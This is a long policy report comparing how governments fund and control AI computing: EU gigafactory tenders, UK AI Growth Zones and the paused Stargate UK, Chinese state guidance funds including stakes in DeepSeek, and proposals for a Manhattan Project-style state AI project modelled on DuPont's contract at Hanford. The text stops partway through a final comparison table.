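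Several groups are still preparing bids. Spain's consortium includes the national and Catalan governments, the bank Santander, the builder ACS, the telecom company Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. In November, Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton announced a Nordic-Baltic bid (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). The tender allows a project to cover several countries, which can share the cost. For example, one government could provide €120 million of the €200 million match and another €80 million.

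The Czech company České Radiokomunikace also wants to bid, by expanding a data center it is already building near Prague. Jan Kavalírek, who works on its gigafactory project, complained in Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* that another unexpected delay looked unprofessional and that bidders needed predictable rules. The company has signed up Multiverse and the German company Polarise as customers for tens of megawatts between them. Multiverse also belongs to the Spanish consortium, so its demand may appear in more than one bid.

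### The bidders' doubts

Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays less encouraging accounts that three participants in the process gave to the news site Reporter. They worried mainly that very few companies want to rent computing to train their own models. They also disliked relying on phase-two money that the EU hasn't approved. Both concerns fit the tender's terms, and the worked example shows how much a site would depend on private customers.

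Two of the other complaints are weaker. One is that public funding covers only the chips, but the 17 percent applies to a much wider range of equipment. The other is that a site must split its computing equally between training models and using them, while demand is closer to 30 percent training and 70 percent use. The equal split in the tender is instead between developer platforms and ready-made services. It applies only to the computing time that public bodies buy from medium sites, and the consortium can sell the rest however it likes.

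The participants' complaint about demand is hard to dismiss because the tender points to the same problem. EuroHPC JU asks bidders for letters of intent and signed contracts from customers, and it admits foreign cloud companies partly to make the early years viable. Still, the participants were anonymous, and companies that hope for better terms have a reason to sound doubtful.

### What a UK growth zone offers

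The UK government adopted the idea of AI Growth Zones in January 2025. Officials speed up planning permission and grid connections in the zones, but companies pay for the data centers and own them. Locating a data center in a zone doesn't by itself give the government computing time or a veto over tenants, so the zones resemble the American leases of federal land more than the EU's purchases.

The government named Culham in Oxfordshire as the first AI Growth Zone before it had chosen a private developer. The site is on land belonging to the UK Atomic Energy Authority. By the end of January 2026, the government had added North East England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland. Private partners include the investment firm Blackstone at Blyth in the North East, the data center developer Vantage in South Wales, and DataVita and CoreWeave in Lanarkshire.

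The most direct financial help is cheaper electricity. In November 2025 the UK government promised discounts from April 2027 for data centers in zones where extra demand would relieve the grid, such as parts of Scotland that produce more wind power than the lines can carry south. The discounts would be up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland and £14 in North East England. A data center that drew a constant 100 megawatts would save up to about £21 million a year in Scotland and £12 million in the North East.

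### Stargate UK

OpenAI, Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale announced Stargate UK in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. OpenAI said it might use up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026 and 31,000 over time. The sites were to include Cobalt Park, in the North East growth zone. The companies presented the project as a way to run OpenAI's models in the UK for work where location matters, such as public services and finance.

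In April 2026 OpenAI paused the project, citing energy costs and regulation. The promised electricity discount was still a year away, and British industrial power prices are among the highest in the developed world. A discount of £14 per megawatt-hour would narrow the price gap with the United States but not close it.

The pause shows that a zone commits no one to much. The government hadn't bought any computing time from the project, so it had no payments to withhold, and the companies had announced targets rather than promised the government a working site. An EU purchase contract would give officials more leverage, since it sets an opening date and lets them refuse to pay if the center isn't ready. But the UK approach puts less taxpayer money at risk. If a company withdraws before building anything, the government loses mainly time and the use of a grid connection that another developer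 might have wanted.

### Control, returns or power

The published complaints from EU bidders are about customers, money and delays. None of the bidders quoted by Lupa.cz or Fakti.bg objects to the Public Governance Body or the European coordinator. This suggests that weak returns are a bigger obstacle than public control.

However, the two are hard to separate completely. An investor who needs official approval to sell a controlling stake may pay less for it, and a foreign tenant who dislikes having its users screened can rent an ordinary data center instead. Control terms can therefore reduce returns even when nobody complains about them directly. They probably reduce them less than the missing phase-two money does, which could be worth more than €800 million to the consortium in the worked example.

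Electricity seems to matter more in the UK, where OpenAI cited its cost as a reason for stopping a project that faced few public control terms. Electricity costs could become a problem for the gigafactories too, since a large site needs 150 megawatts at full size and the consortium pays the bill. A bidder with cheap power has an advantage that the EU's 17 percent contribution can't easily offset, because the contribution depends on the cost of the equipment, not the cost of running it.

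So far EuroHPC JU has responded to the shortage of bids by changing the dates but not the terms. If consortia submit good bids for the large sites by December 30, their main problem was probably a lack of time. If they don't, committing the phase-two money earlier would address their doubts more directly than loosening the control rules. But the public would then take on more of the risk that customers never arrive, and governments would have to decide whether the extra capacity is worth that risk.

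## The case for state-guided investment funds: China's semiconductor and AI funds

When private investors hesitate to build an AI gigafactory, the EU offers to buy some of its computing time. China's government more often becomes an investor itself, through its guidance funds.

*Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025), a set of national rules from the office of China's cabinet, presents the official case for these funds. Under the rules, government funds should invest where "the market fails to function adequately," attract other capital, and supply "patient capital" that can wait many years for a return. Officials choose the industries, but they must leave daily management and the choice of investments to professional managers.

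There is a reasonable economic argument for state-guided funds. A private fund that must repay its investors in ten years will avoid a chip-equipment maker that needs fifteen to become profitable. If that company eventually lets Chinese factories stop relying on foreign suppliers, much of the benefit goes to the factories, so a private investor has no reason to take it into account.

Private money had also become scarce. Leia Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023, as tensions with the United States grew. Chinese regulators worsened the shortage with their 2021 crackdown on technology companies, which left domestic investors with fewer ways to sell their shares.

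### How a guidance fund works

A national ministry, province or city creates a guidance fund, sets its fundraising target and supplies part of the money, according to *Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The government founder and the other investors, which may include state banks, insurers, local governments and private companies, are called limited partners. They share the profits but don't choose the investments, and they can lose no more than they put in.

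A fund manager picks the companies and negotiates the price, typically for an annual fee and a share of any profit. The State Council wants agencies to select managers competitively and to base the fee on money that investors have paid in or the fund has invested. Otherwise a manager could earn more just by announcing a larger target. Agencies may send observers. Under Fujian's version of the rules, the provincial Department of Finance's *福建省省级政府投资基金管理办法* (2025), departments should generally stay out of investment decisions and not name the companies a fund should buy.

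Local governments often add a reinvestment requirement. Suppose a city puts 200 million yuan into a fund and sets a ratio of 1.5. The manager must then invest 300 million yuan in companies that are based in the city or willing to move there. The city gets jobs and tax revenue even if the fund performs badly, but the manager may have to pass over a better company elsewhere. If twenty cities compete for the same robot makers, much of the money only moves companies around the country. The State Council therefore encourages governments to reduce or drop these ratios, and it forbids them to set up funds to attract business.

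The last step is the exit, when the fund sells its shares and divides the proceeds. It can sell after a stock-market listing, to another investor, or back to the company. Some contracts require the company to buy back the shares and guarantee the fund a fixed return, which makes the investment in effect a loan. A startup with this kind of contract owes the state money when it can least afford to pay, so the fund isn't providing patient capital. Wang Jinghua (2026), in *从扩规模到提质量*, an analysis for the rating agency Dagong, reports that the State Council ordered a crackdown on such disguised debt in June 2026.

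### One billion yuan, worked through

Suppose the central government puts 1 billion yuan into a national fund, and provinces and state banks add another 1 billion. The national fund uses the 2 billion yuan to supply a quarter of the capital for several smaller funds, which invest in companies. Other investors supply the remaining 6 billion. The smaller funds now have 8 billion yuan to invest, so officials can say that each central yuan drew in seven more.

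That claim depends on who the other investors are. The Chinese term for outside money, translated as "social capital," includes anything that doesn't come from a government budget. According to a translator's note to the State Council's rules, this covers money from state-owned companies and state banks. If such institutions provided 4 billion of the 6 billion yuan in outside money, the state would have supplied 6 billion yuan in total and private investors 2 billion. Each yuan of state money would then have drawn in a third of a yuan of private money.

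Some private investors might also have bought the same shares without the fund. If half of their money would have gone into these companies anyway, the fund attracted 1 billion yuan in additional private investment, one-seventh of the official figure.

Funds that take more risk generally need more government money. The Xiamen Municipal Government's *厦门市运用政府投资基金赋能产业链发展的若干措施* (2025) raised the cap on the government's share to 70 percent for a 5-billion-yuan fund that backs young technology companies. At that cap, each yuan of government money is matched by only 0.43 yuan from other investors. Two of the State Council's goals therefore conflict, because the companies that most need patient capital are the ones that outside investors are least willing to back.

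### The national funds

The best-known national fund is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund," which the government set up in 2014 to build a domestic chip industry. It has since added two larger phases.

| Fund | Start | Size (billion yuan) | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor fund, phase one | 2014 | 138.7 | Chip factories, equipment and materials |
| Semiconductor fund, phase two | 2019 | 204 | The chip supply chain |
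| Semiconductor fund, phase three | 2024 | 344 | AI chips and chipmaking equipment, among others |
| National AI industry fund | January 2025 | 60.06 | Computing, data, models, robots and self-driving vehicles |
| National venture guidance fund | December 2025 | 100 | Young companies in chips, quantum technology, medicine and AI |

By Leia Wang's figures, the three phases of the semiconductor fund total 687 billion yuan, or about $98 billion. That is less than a quarter of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on capital projects in 2025. The funds make more difference to a chip-equipment maker that few private investors would back than they could in a race to build data centers.

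The table also counts some money twice. Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) reports that the AI fund got 60 billion of its 60.06 billion yuan from the third phase of the semiconductor fund, its only limited partner. The AI fund itself therefore raised almost nothing from private investors, and can attract them only as co-investors in the companies it backs. The semiconductor fund's third phase in turn got about a third of its capital from China's six largest state banks.

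The venture guidance fund is closer to the textbook model. It works through three regional funds of roughly 30 billion to 47 billion yuan each, which had signed more than 25 deals by the time Leia Wang wrote. Officials said in March 2025 that they expected to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan, ten times the central contribution, but that total included money from local governments as well as private investors.

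### What the AI fund bought

On October 19, 2026, Wei Wei of the industry ministry said the AI fund had invested in high-quality projects but did not name them. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) identified three publicly disclosed direct investments, all in leading model developers. The fund put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek and 1.4 billion yuan into Kling, a video-generation company owned by Kuaishou. It also joined a funding round that valued Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, at $35 billion.

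Sina's longer list, which draws on company registrations and press reports, has about 16 investments, including stakes in the speech and language company iFlytek and the robot maker Deep Robotics. Known spending after 21 months is about 5.4 billion yuan, or 9 percent of the fund. The true total is probably higher because some deals have no public price. The fund has a 13-year life, so its managers don't need to invest the money quickly.

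DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in June 2026, its first outside funding. The luggage maker Anhui Korrun later disclosed that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265 percent of DeepSeek, which implies a valuation of about 351 billion yuan (AsiaOne, *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026)). At that valuation, the AI fund's 980 million yuan bought about 0.28 percent of the company.

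In May, udn's *大基金領投DeepSeek 首次涉足AI大模型領域* reported that the semiconductor fund would lead DeepSeek's funding round. The AI fund took part instead, and supplied only about 2 percent of the money. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan himself, roughly 20 times the AI fund's contribution, and Tencent put in about 10 billion.

The state fund got unusual terms. Other outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and a five-year ban on selling, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. The state fund bought its shares directly and kept its votes. Its 0.28 percent stake is too small to outvote anyone, but Chinese law gives direct shareholders the right to see a company's accounts. The US government owns a much larger share of Intel but has no right to its internal information.

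DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan in the fall. World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that state investors supplied more than a fifth of the new money and that most outsiders again got no votes. Some state institutions stayed out because they wouldn't accept the structure. IT之家 reports that Liang held about 67 percent after both rounds, just above the two-thirds majority that Chinese company law requires for the largest decisions. The AI fund's original stake would now be worth about 1.4 billion yuan, a paper gain of about 45 percent in five months.

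The AI fund's investment seems to have added little, though, because another investor would almost certainly have bought the shares. By June, insiders said DeepSeek was sure to find investors and the open question was who would qualify, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek完成約510億A輪融資，投資方包括國家AI產業基金和騰訊等* (2026). The purchase also fits poorly with the government's instructions to its own funds. In January 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's main planning agency) and three other departments told funds to invest early, in small companies, and to avoid crowding out private capital, in *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026).

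An older fund, the China Internet Investment Fund, offers better evidence of patient investing. The fund, which also holds small stakes with special rights in some Chinese internet companies, led a 600-million-yuan investment in the speech-recognition company Unisound in 2018 and waited seven years for it to list in Hong Kong. It also invested in the robot maker Unitree in 2022, four years before Unitree's shares soared on their first day of trading. By October 2026, 36 of its investments had gone public. However, the fund didn't necessarily profit from these listings, and it doesn't disclose how much it put into AI.

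### Whether outside money followed

*Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) uses Chinese-language sources to compare the funds' fundraising targets with the amounts they raised. By early 2020, officials had created 1,741 funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan. The funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43 percent of the target. Some were still raising money, so part of the gap could close. The total raised includes public money, so the state attracted much less than 4.76 trillion yuan in outside capital.

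Wei, Ang and Jia (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*. They used the database of Zero2IPO, a Chinese research firm that tracks investors and deals through public records, and found that the funds raised less capital than they had targeted. The shortfall doesn't seem to have narrowed much since. Yang (2025), in *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图*, gives a combined target of about 12.19 trillion yuan by 2023 and about 4.5 trillion under management in mid-2024. The two figures may not cover exactly the same funds, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

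State-linked investors now supply more than 80 percent of the money in China's venture and private-equity market. The timing suggests that much of this share reflects private investors pulling back for reasons other than being crowded out by the state. Foreign investors were leaving because of political tension, and domestic investors had lost some of their usual sources of money, so the state's share would have risen even if the state had invested no more than before. Measuring crowding out would require comparing similar companies or regions with and without a new guidance fund, which national totals don't allow.

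Some better evidence comes from individual deals. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman, 2024) compares the investments of Chinese government and private venture funds. Government funds spread their money more widely across the country and chose AI companies with weaker records. Those companies then improved, and private funds tended to invest in them afterward, especially when the first investor was a government fund from the company's hometown.

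One explanation is that local officials know things about a company that distant investors don't, so their investment is a useful signal. That would support the official case. But a hometown government can also give the company contracts, land or data, which would attract private investors even if the officials had no special insight. And a private fund that follows the government into one company may invest less in another, so total private investment may not rise.

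*Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2024) reports a field experiment in which Chinese fund managers rated profiles of possible investors with randomly varied characteristics. The managers had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers would use their ratings to match them with real investors. On average, private managers disliked investors with government ties, and the best-performing managers disliked them most. Political interference seemed to be the main reason. State money may therefore go disproportionately to weaker managers, who have fewer alternatives.

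The State Council's promise not to interfere addresses this problem, but the same rules call for Communist Party leadership throughout the management process. A manager will therefore probably not feel completely free to reject a project that a senior official likes.

Leia Wang argues that funds with nominal lives of 15 to 20 years usually have much shorter investment horizons in practice, because national managers pass money to regional funds and private firms rather than investing it themselves. Each layer has its own investors to satisfy. The State Council has told funds to limit the number of layers.

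### The failures

The most notorious failure was a local project, Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC), which started in 2017 with plans to spend 128 billion yuan on an advanced chip plant. A district government in Wuhan held 10 percent of the company, and the private partner that held the other 90 percent had put in no money. HSMC hired a famous former executive of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and bought an advanced lithography machine, which it then pledged as collateral for a loan. The district disclosed a serious funding gap in 2020 and took over the company. HSMC sent its workers home in 2021 without having made a chip.

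Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip company majority-owned by Tsinghua University's holding company, had real factories and products. It borrowed heavily to buy other companies, defaulted on its bonds in late 2020 and went through a court-supervised restructuring. In 2025 a court gave its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption.

In July 2022 China's anti-corruption agency announced investigations of Ding Wenwu, who ran the semiconductor fund, and Lu Jun, the former head of Sino IC Capital, the company that managed the fund's investments. These cases are damaging for the official model because the state's representative and the professional manager were supposed to check each other, and both came under investigation.

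Venture investors, however, expect most of their investments to fail. Suppose a fund invests 1 billion yuan in each of 20 companies. If 16 fail completely, three return the original money and one returns 25 billion, the fund makes a profit of 8 billion yuan. The argument for accepting failures can be even stronger for public funds, since a successful chipmaker may benefit the country in ways that never reach the fund's accounts. Leia Wang notes that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies closed in two years. She thinks the apparent waste serves Beijing's goals, as it did when state money helped build the solar-panel and electric-vehicle industries.

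The reply works well for a competent company whose technology turns out not to sell, but not for HSMC, where an official could have seen the problem by checking whether the majority owner had paid for its shares. People who cite solar panels and electric vehicles are also choosing industries whose outcomes they already know. And officials can defend any loss by appealing to benefits to the country if those benefits can't be measured.

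Officials also face a dilemma about punishment. If managers go to jail when investments fail, they will buy shares in companies that are already successful, and the AI fund's purchase of DeepSeek shares looks a bit like that. But corrupt managers can pass off theft as bad luck if they never face consequences. The State Council's policy is to judge a fund by its whole portfolio over its life and protect managers who followed the rules and researched their investments. This is sensible, but it makes good records essential, and the national AI fund hasn't published even a list of what it owns.

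### Chips and frontier models

The record on chips is fairly strong. The semiconductor fund's first phase backed the chip manufacturer SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and the equipment supplier NAURA. SMIC was making an advanced processor for Huawei's phones by 2023 despite American export controls. YMTC became a serious competitor in memory chips, even though Tsinghua Unigroup, which helped found it, went bankrupt.

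However, the fund shares the credit with export controls, which pushed Chinese customers toward domestic suppliers. Those suppliers would have gained business even without new state shareholders. China also still has far too few advanced AI chips. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) identifies restricted access to chips and chipmaking equipment as a bottleneck that even massive state support will struggle to overcome, and criticizes how inefficiently China allocates the chips it has.

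The funds deserve much less credit for China's frontier models. DeepSeek released V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, and then V4 in April 2026, all before it took any outside money. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, could pay for them with the fortune he had made running a hedge fund. Alibaba and ByteDance could likewise pay for their models out of their very large businesses. RAND attributes most of the growth in Chinese AI to private technology companies, and says the state helps them compete through research, talent and subsidized computing.

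State investors were more important to Zhipu, another model developer. It raised 3 billion yuan in December 2024 from a group that included a state-backed Beijing investor, and more than 1 billion yuan in early 2025 from investors including a fund owned by the city of Hangzhou, according to HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*. Zhipu said it would use the Hangzhou money partly to serve businesses in the surrounding region. Zhipu had no hedge fund or shopping platform behind it and may have needed these investors, so it is a better example of additionality than DeepSeek.

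The chip investments may also have helped the models indirectly. DeepSeek's V4 can run on Huawei chips, which Huawei depends on SMIC to manufacture. Without domestic chips, DeepSeek would be more exposed to new export controls. The funds' best contribution to frontier AI may therefore be at the bottom of the supply chain, where private investors were scarcest.

None of this has yet put Chinese models in the lead. In May 2026 the US government's AI evaluation center judged DeepSeek's V4-Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models, a wider gap than DeepSeek had acknowledged, according to Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026). The center used nine benchmarks and kept two of them private so that developers couldn't train for them. The center belongs to a rival government, but the private benchmarks make its result harder to dismiss.

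Defenders can fairly say that leading the frontier was never the funds' main purpose. According to an essay from Harvard Kennedy School, a lead in language models doesn't automatically bring a lead in using AI in the physical world. Spreading AI that widely takes central guidance, state investment in companies that apply AI, manufacturers willing to put robots on the factory floor, and a large domestic market. The funds' portfolios fit this account, with many robot makers and relatively few model developers.

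DeepSeek's second round could change this, because the company is now spending heavily on data centers and got more than 21 billion yuan of the new money from state investors. But its two rounds raised a total of about 157 billion yuan ($23 billion), while OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. State investors could supply the difference if Beijing decided to, but DeepSeek would still have to obtain the chips.

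## The case for government-owned plants run by contractors: the Manhattan Project

Supporters of government ownership want the state to own the computing and the models, and to hire companies to build and run them. The United States made the atomic bomb this way, and the 2024 congressional commission wanted to do the same for AI. China's guidance funds, by contrast, make the state one shareholder among many in companies that still run themselves.

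The strongest part of the modern case is protection against theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect model weights from a determined state without government help. A government can also impose measures that a company can't adopt alone. For example, American employers can't turn away foreign applicants on security grounds unless the government requires it.

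Advocates also worry that companies, which need to win customers and have limited cash, might release models before they finish testing them. A state project with a secure lead could take the time to finish testing. But that depends more on the lead than on state ownership, since a government that feared losing to China might hurry as much as any company.

Advocates' last argument is that elected governments should decide whether to build a model that could change the military balance or put millions of people out of work.

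### A joint project with allies

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, sets out the most detailed plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under the five-phase plan, the United States would lead a project with allies such as the UK, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI.

1. The governments agree on funding, partners and a location. Companies will already have ordered the current generation of chips, so the project commits to buying the next one.
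2. The project builds a computing cluster and trains one frontier model, with risk assessments and tests throughout. Member countries use the model through a central service, or licensed companies and agencies receive the weights and adapt them.
3. If the pilot works, the governments decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster and a new model.
4. Chipmakers sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps only to the project. Private developers can join it or work with older chips.
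5. The project reassures rivals such as China by sharing evidence about its training runs, without letting them join.

The fourth phase would change the industry most. Belfield accepts that it would reduce the number of Western frontier projects from perhaps four to one. He also expects more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas about how to train models.

Security measures would also drive away some good researchers and slow the rest down. Staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones, disclose their finances and ask permission to travel to conferences.

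Washington would make the final decisions after consulting its allies. The allies could threaten to leave, which would give them some influence because the Netherlands makes the essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. But that influence would be limited because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection.

Belfield ranks a private project, a US national project and an allied project on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse, but last on feasibility. The national project, which is closest to the original Manhattan Project, comes first only on security and last on three other qualities. These rankings are one researcher's judgments, and the security ranking is debatable because the Soviet Union's spies in the wartime project included several Americans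 as well as Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist.

### What the project would cost

Belfield wrote in September 2024 that a frontier training run might need a five-gigawatt data center by 2030. He expected this to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, enough that even the largest companies would be "betting the company." Stargate's original figures imply $50 billion per gigawatt, or $250 billion for five gigawatts.

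This was a good reason to pool money in 2024, but it is weaker now. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together forecast more than double that $250 billion in capital spending for 2026 alone. Although that money has to cover many sites and uses, the companies no longer obviously need a government to pay for a cluster of this size. The case for state ownership now depends much more on security and control.

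Belfield models the allied project on the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter program, which he acknowledges is notorious for delays and overruns. He puts its initial research and development cost at $400 billion, but that figure is closer to the cost of developing and buying all the American aircraft.

He considers full nationalization very unlikely. The government would have to buy the companies at market price or seize them by law, and OpenAI alone was seeking a $1.4 trillion valuation in the fall of 2026. He therefore wants the companies to join willingly and make a profit. Even his state-led plan is closer to a joint venture than to the wartime arrangement.

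### Safety rules for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks what rules a centralized US government AI project would need, but takes no position on whether the government should centralize development. Her main proposal is a board of technical experts. Congress would give the board legal power to approve or reject each new training run, so the project's managers couldn't simply overrule it.

Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, because people responsible for reducing a risk may be tempted to underestimate it. Engineers would report to leaders at regular intervals, after any large increase in computing, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous.

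Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously.

These rules deal with a problem that government ownership doesn't solve. If a company trains a dangerous model, the government can at least regulate the company from outside, but if the government trains it, the officials who want the model also control the project. Someone else therefore needs the power to stop them.

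### What DuPont agreed to

The Manhattan Project was one of many wartime programs in which companies ran government-owned plants. Congress began funding privately operated munitions factories in 1940, and at the peak there were 77. Those factories mostly made things that industry already understood, but nobody had built a plutonium plant before the Manhattan Project.

In the fall of 1942 General Leslie Groves, who directed the project for the Army, asked the chemical company DuPont to build and run a plant. DuPont had built five major explosives facilities for the government during the First World War, and its engineers designed the company's own plants. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, Groves told executives that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer.

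DuPont was reluctant. It had no experience with nuclear physics, and its experts thought that regular production in 1945 was possible but unlikely. The government, DuPont and the University of Chicago later described the difficulty in their *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*. By September 1943, scientists had made a total of four millionths of a pound of plutonium. The plant at Hanford, in Washington State, was supposed to make about a pound a day, 250,000 times as much.

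No sensible company would have offered a fixed price for that work. DuPont signed a short letter contract on December 21, 1942, and worked under it for about nine months before the formal contract was ready. The Army also used letter contracts elsewhere. Harshaw Chemical in Cleveland got one in January 1944 and a full contract in May, according to Department of Energy records.

Under the formal cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government paid all of DuPont's costs and a fee of one dollar. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" for its profits from the First World War, and its leaders wanted to avoid that accusation again. They gave the government all patent rights from the project, and DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, said the company would leave the atomic weapons business after the war.

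DuPont wanted protection much more than a fee. If the cooling water stopped for a few seconds and the safety devices failed, the remaining water could start to boil within three seconds. The reactor might then burst and spread radioactive smoke over the surrounding area. The three parties agreed in the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* that a company working only for the war effort couldn't justly risk its own resources. The government accepted responsibility even for harm caused by DuPont's judgment or its employees' mistakes.

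This indemnity was extremely broad. An ordinary company has a reason to be careful because it pays for at least some of its errors. DuPont stood to neither gain nor lose money, so the government relied on the company's professional pride, its reputation and its wish to win the war.

Some costs also long outlasted the contract. The planners expected each year of full operation to require indefinite storage for 25 million gallons of radioactive waste. The Department of Energy's *Authority Review Metal Fabrication Contractor Sites* later examined who had authority to clean up other sites that had worked for the project, and noted that DuPont and the University of Chicago had been indemnified agents of the government.

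### Who made the decisions at Hanford

DuPont demanded "complete control," and Groves liked the idea because it spared him from coordinating a company and a university. In practice, DuPont controlled the engineering and daily management but shared the largest decisions with the scientists and the Army.

Usually, DuPont recommended a process or piece of equipment, scientists at the University of Chicago reviewed it, and the government approved it. At the smaller plutonium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, DuPont would not accept responsibility for whether the design was adequate, so the Chicago scientists had to approve every design feature.

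The Army decided how many reactors to build at Hanford, and so how much to pay for speed. The original plan had four. DuPont prepared a schedule of how quickly one, two, three or four reactors could produce the plutonium the military wanted, and the Army's contracting officer ordered three.

Groves oversaw the contractors and set general policy with the approval of a small military committee and a committee of scientists. He could therefore overrule DuPont on the project's goals, but he had no comparable group of engineers to take over if he disliked the company's work.

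Secrecy made independent checks harder. Engineers and supervisors were told what to do but not why, and construction workers didn't know what they were building. The parties themselves wrote that extreme secrecy had harmed the speed and quality of the work. Such secrecy would be a particularly bad model for AI, because the engineers who work directly with a system are likely to be the first to notice a dangerous ability. An engineer who doesn't know the project's purpose may not recognize the danger or know whom to tell.

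### What DuPont's independence contributed

In November 1942 DuPont learned that scientists were studying two other ways to make material for a bomb. Before accepting the job, it suggested that the government compare them with plutonium. Officials formed a committee of five, including three DuPont employees, which reviewed the options and reported in December.

Letting a possible contractor fill most of the seats on such a committee would normally be a bad idea. But DuPont wanted neither the profit nor the job, so its employees had little reason to favor plutonium. An AI developer would have a much stronger interest in the answer if the government asked whether to expand its project.

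DuPont's caution also saved the reactors. In the 1943 memorandum, the parties warned that radioactive by-products might "poison" a reactor by absorbing the neutrons that kept it running. The plan then was for about 1,500 tubes of uranium in each reactor, but DuPont built them with 2,004 because its engineers wanted a margin in case the physicists' calculations were wrong. Some of the scientists thought such caution wasted time.

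When the first large reactor started up in September 1944, its power fell within hours. The cause was xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons very strongly. The operators overcame the effect by filling the extra tubes with uranium. Without those tubes, DuPont might have had to rebuild reactors that were already too radioactive to modify easily.

DuPont could add the extra tubes partly because the government was paying for them. The tubes took money and time, so a company working for a fixed price would have had a reason to leave them out. The main complaint about this kind of contract is usually that it gives the company little incentive to control costs, but here that made it easier to be careful.

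### The other contractors

More companies shared the work at Oak Ridge. The engineering firm Stone & Webster designed and built the Y-12 plant, which separated uranium with powerful magnets. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley supplied experimental data, and Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of the photography company Kodak, operated the plant.

In January 1943, Groves shocked the Y-12 contractors by insisting that the first group of 96 separation tanks be working by July 1, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website. The government could order the companies to hurry, but the technology was untested, and they missed the date by months.

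Union Carbide operated K-25, a nearby plant that separated uranium by pumping it as a gas through fine barriers. Other companies had designed and built the plant. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman both accepted a fixed monthly fee on top of their costs, so DuPont's one-dollar fee was unusual even within the project. None of the operators owned the plants they ran or could sell what they made there.

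The University of California, a nonprofit contractor, handled payroll and purchasing for Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, was a professor at the university, but he took orders from Groves, and the university had little say over the research.

The University of Chicago had more influence at Hanford because it reviewed DuPont's technical decisions. So the contractors had quite different roles. The University of California mainly provided administration, Chicago provided expert review, and DuPont provided most of the engineering and management. A government that wanted to copy the model for AI would have to decide which of these it needed. It could easily hire a university to manage a payroll, but hiring a contractor to train a frontier model would be much closer to hiring DuPont.

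### What Congress knew

Congress paid for the project but hardly supervised it. Belfield writes that the administration put much of the money into a secret account and hid it from the cabinet and the vice president. Belfield says it was hidden from Congress too, which is slightly too strong, because from early 1944 the War Department told a handful of congressional leaders about the bomb so that they could get the money approved without a debate. Most members voted for the money without knowing what it was for.

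Supporters of the wartime system can argue that a public debate would have alerted Germany. The same argument would be harder to make for AI, because a government couldn't easily hide a five-gigawatt campus. Epoch AI can already track large data centers from satellite images and permits. The government could still hide what it was training there, which is what most needs supervision.

Belfield thinks an allied project would be more open because several parliaments would have to debate its cost, and because companies and allies would demand information before they invested. That seems likely at first, but once the money was committed, officials could restrict information for security reasons, as they do in other military programs. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would offer more lasting protection because it would have to approve each new step.

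### The wartime contracts and today's deals

The table compares DuPont's contract with four current arrangements and the proposed allied project.

| Arrangement | Who pays? | Who owns the assets? | Who operates them? | Who can veto decisions? | Who bears the losses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont at Hanford | Government, all costs plus one dollar | Government, including patents | DuPont | The Army, with scientific review by the University of Chicago | Government |
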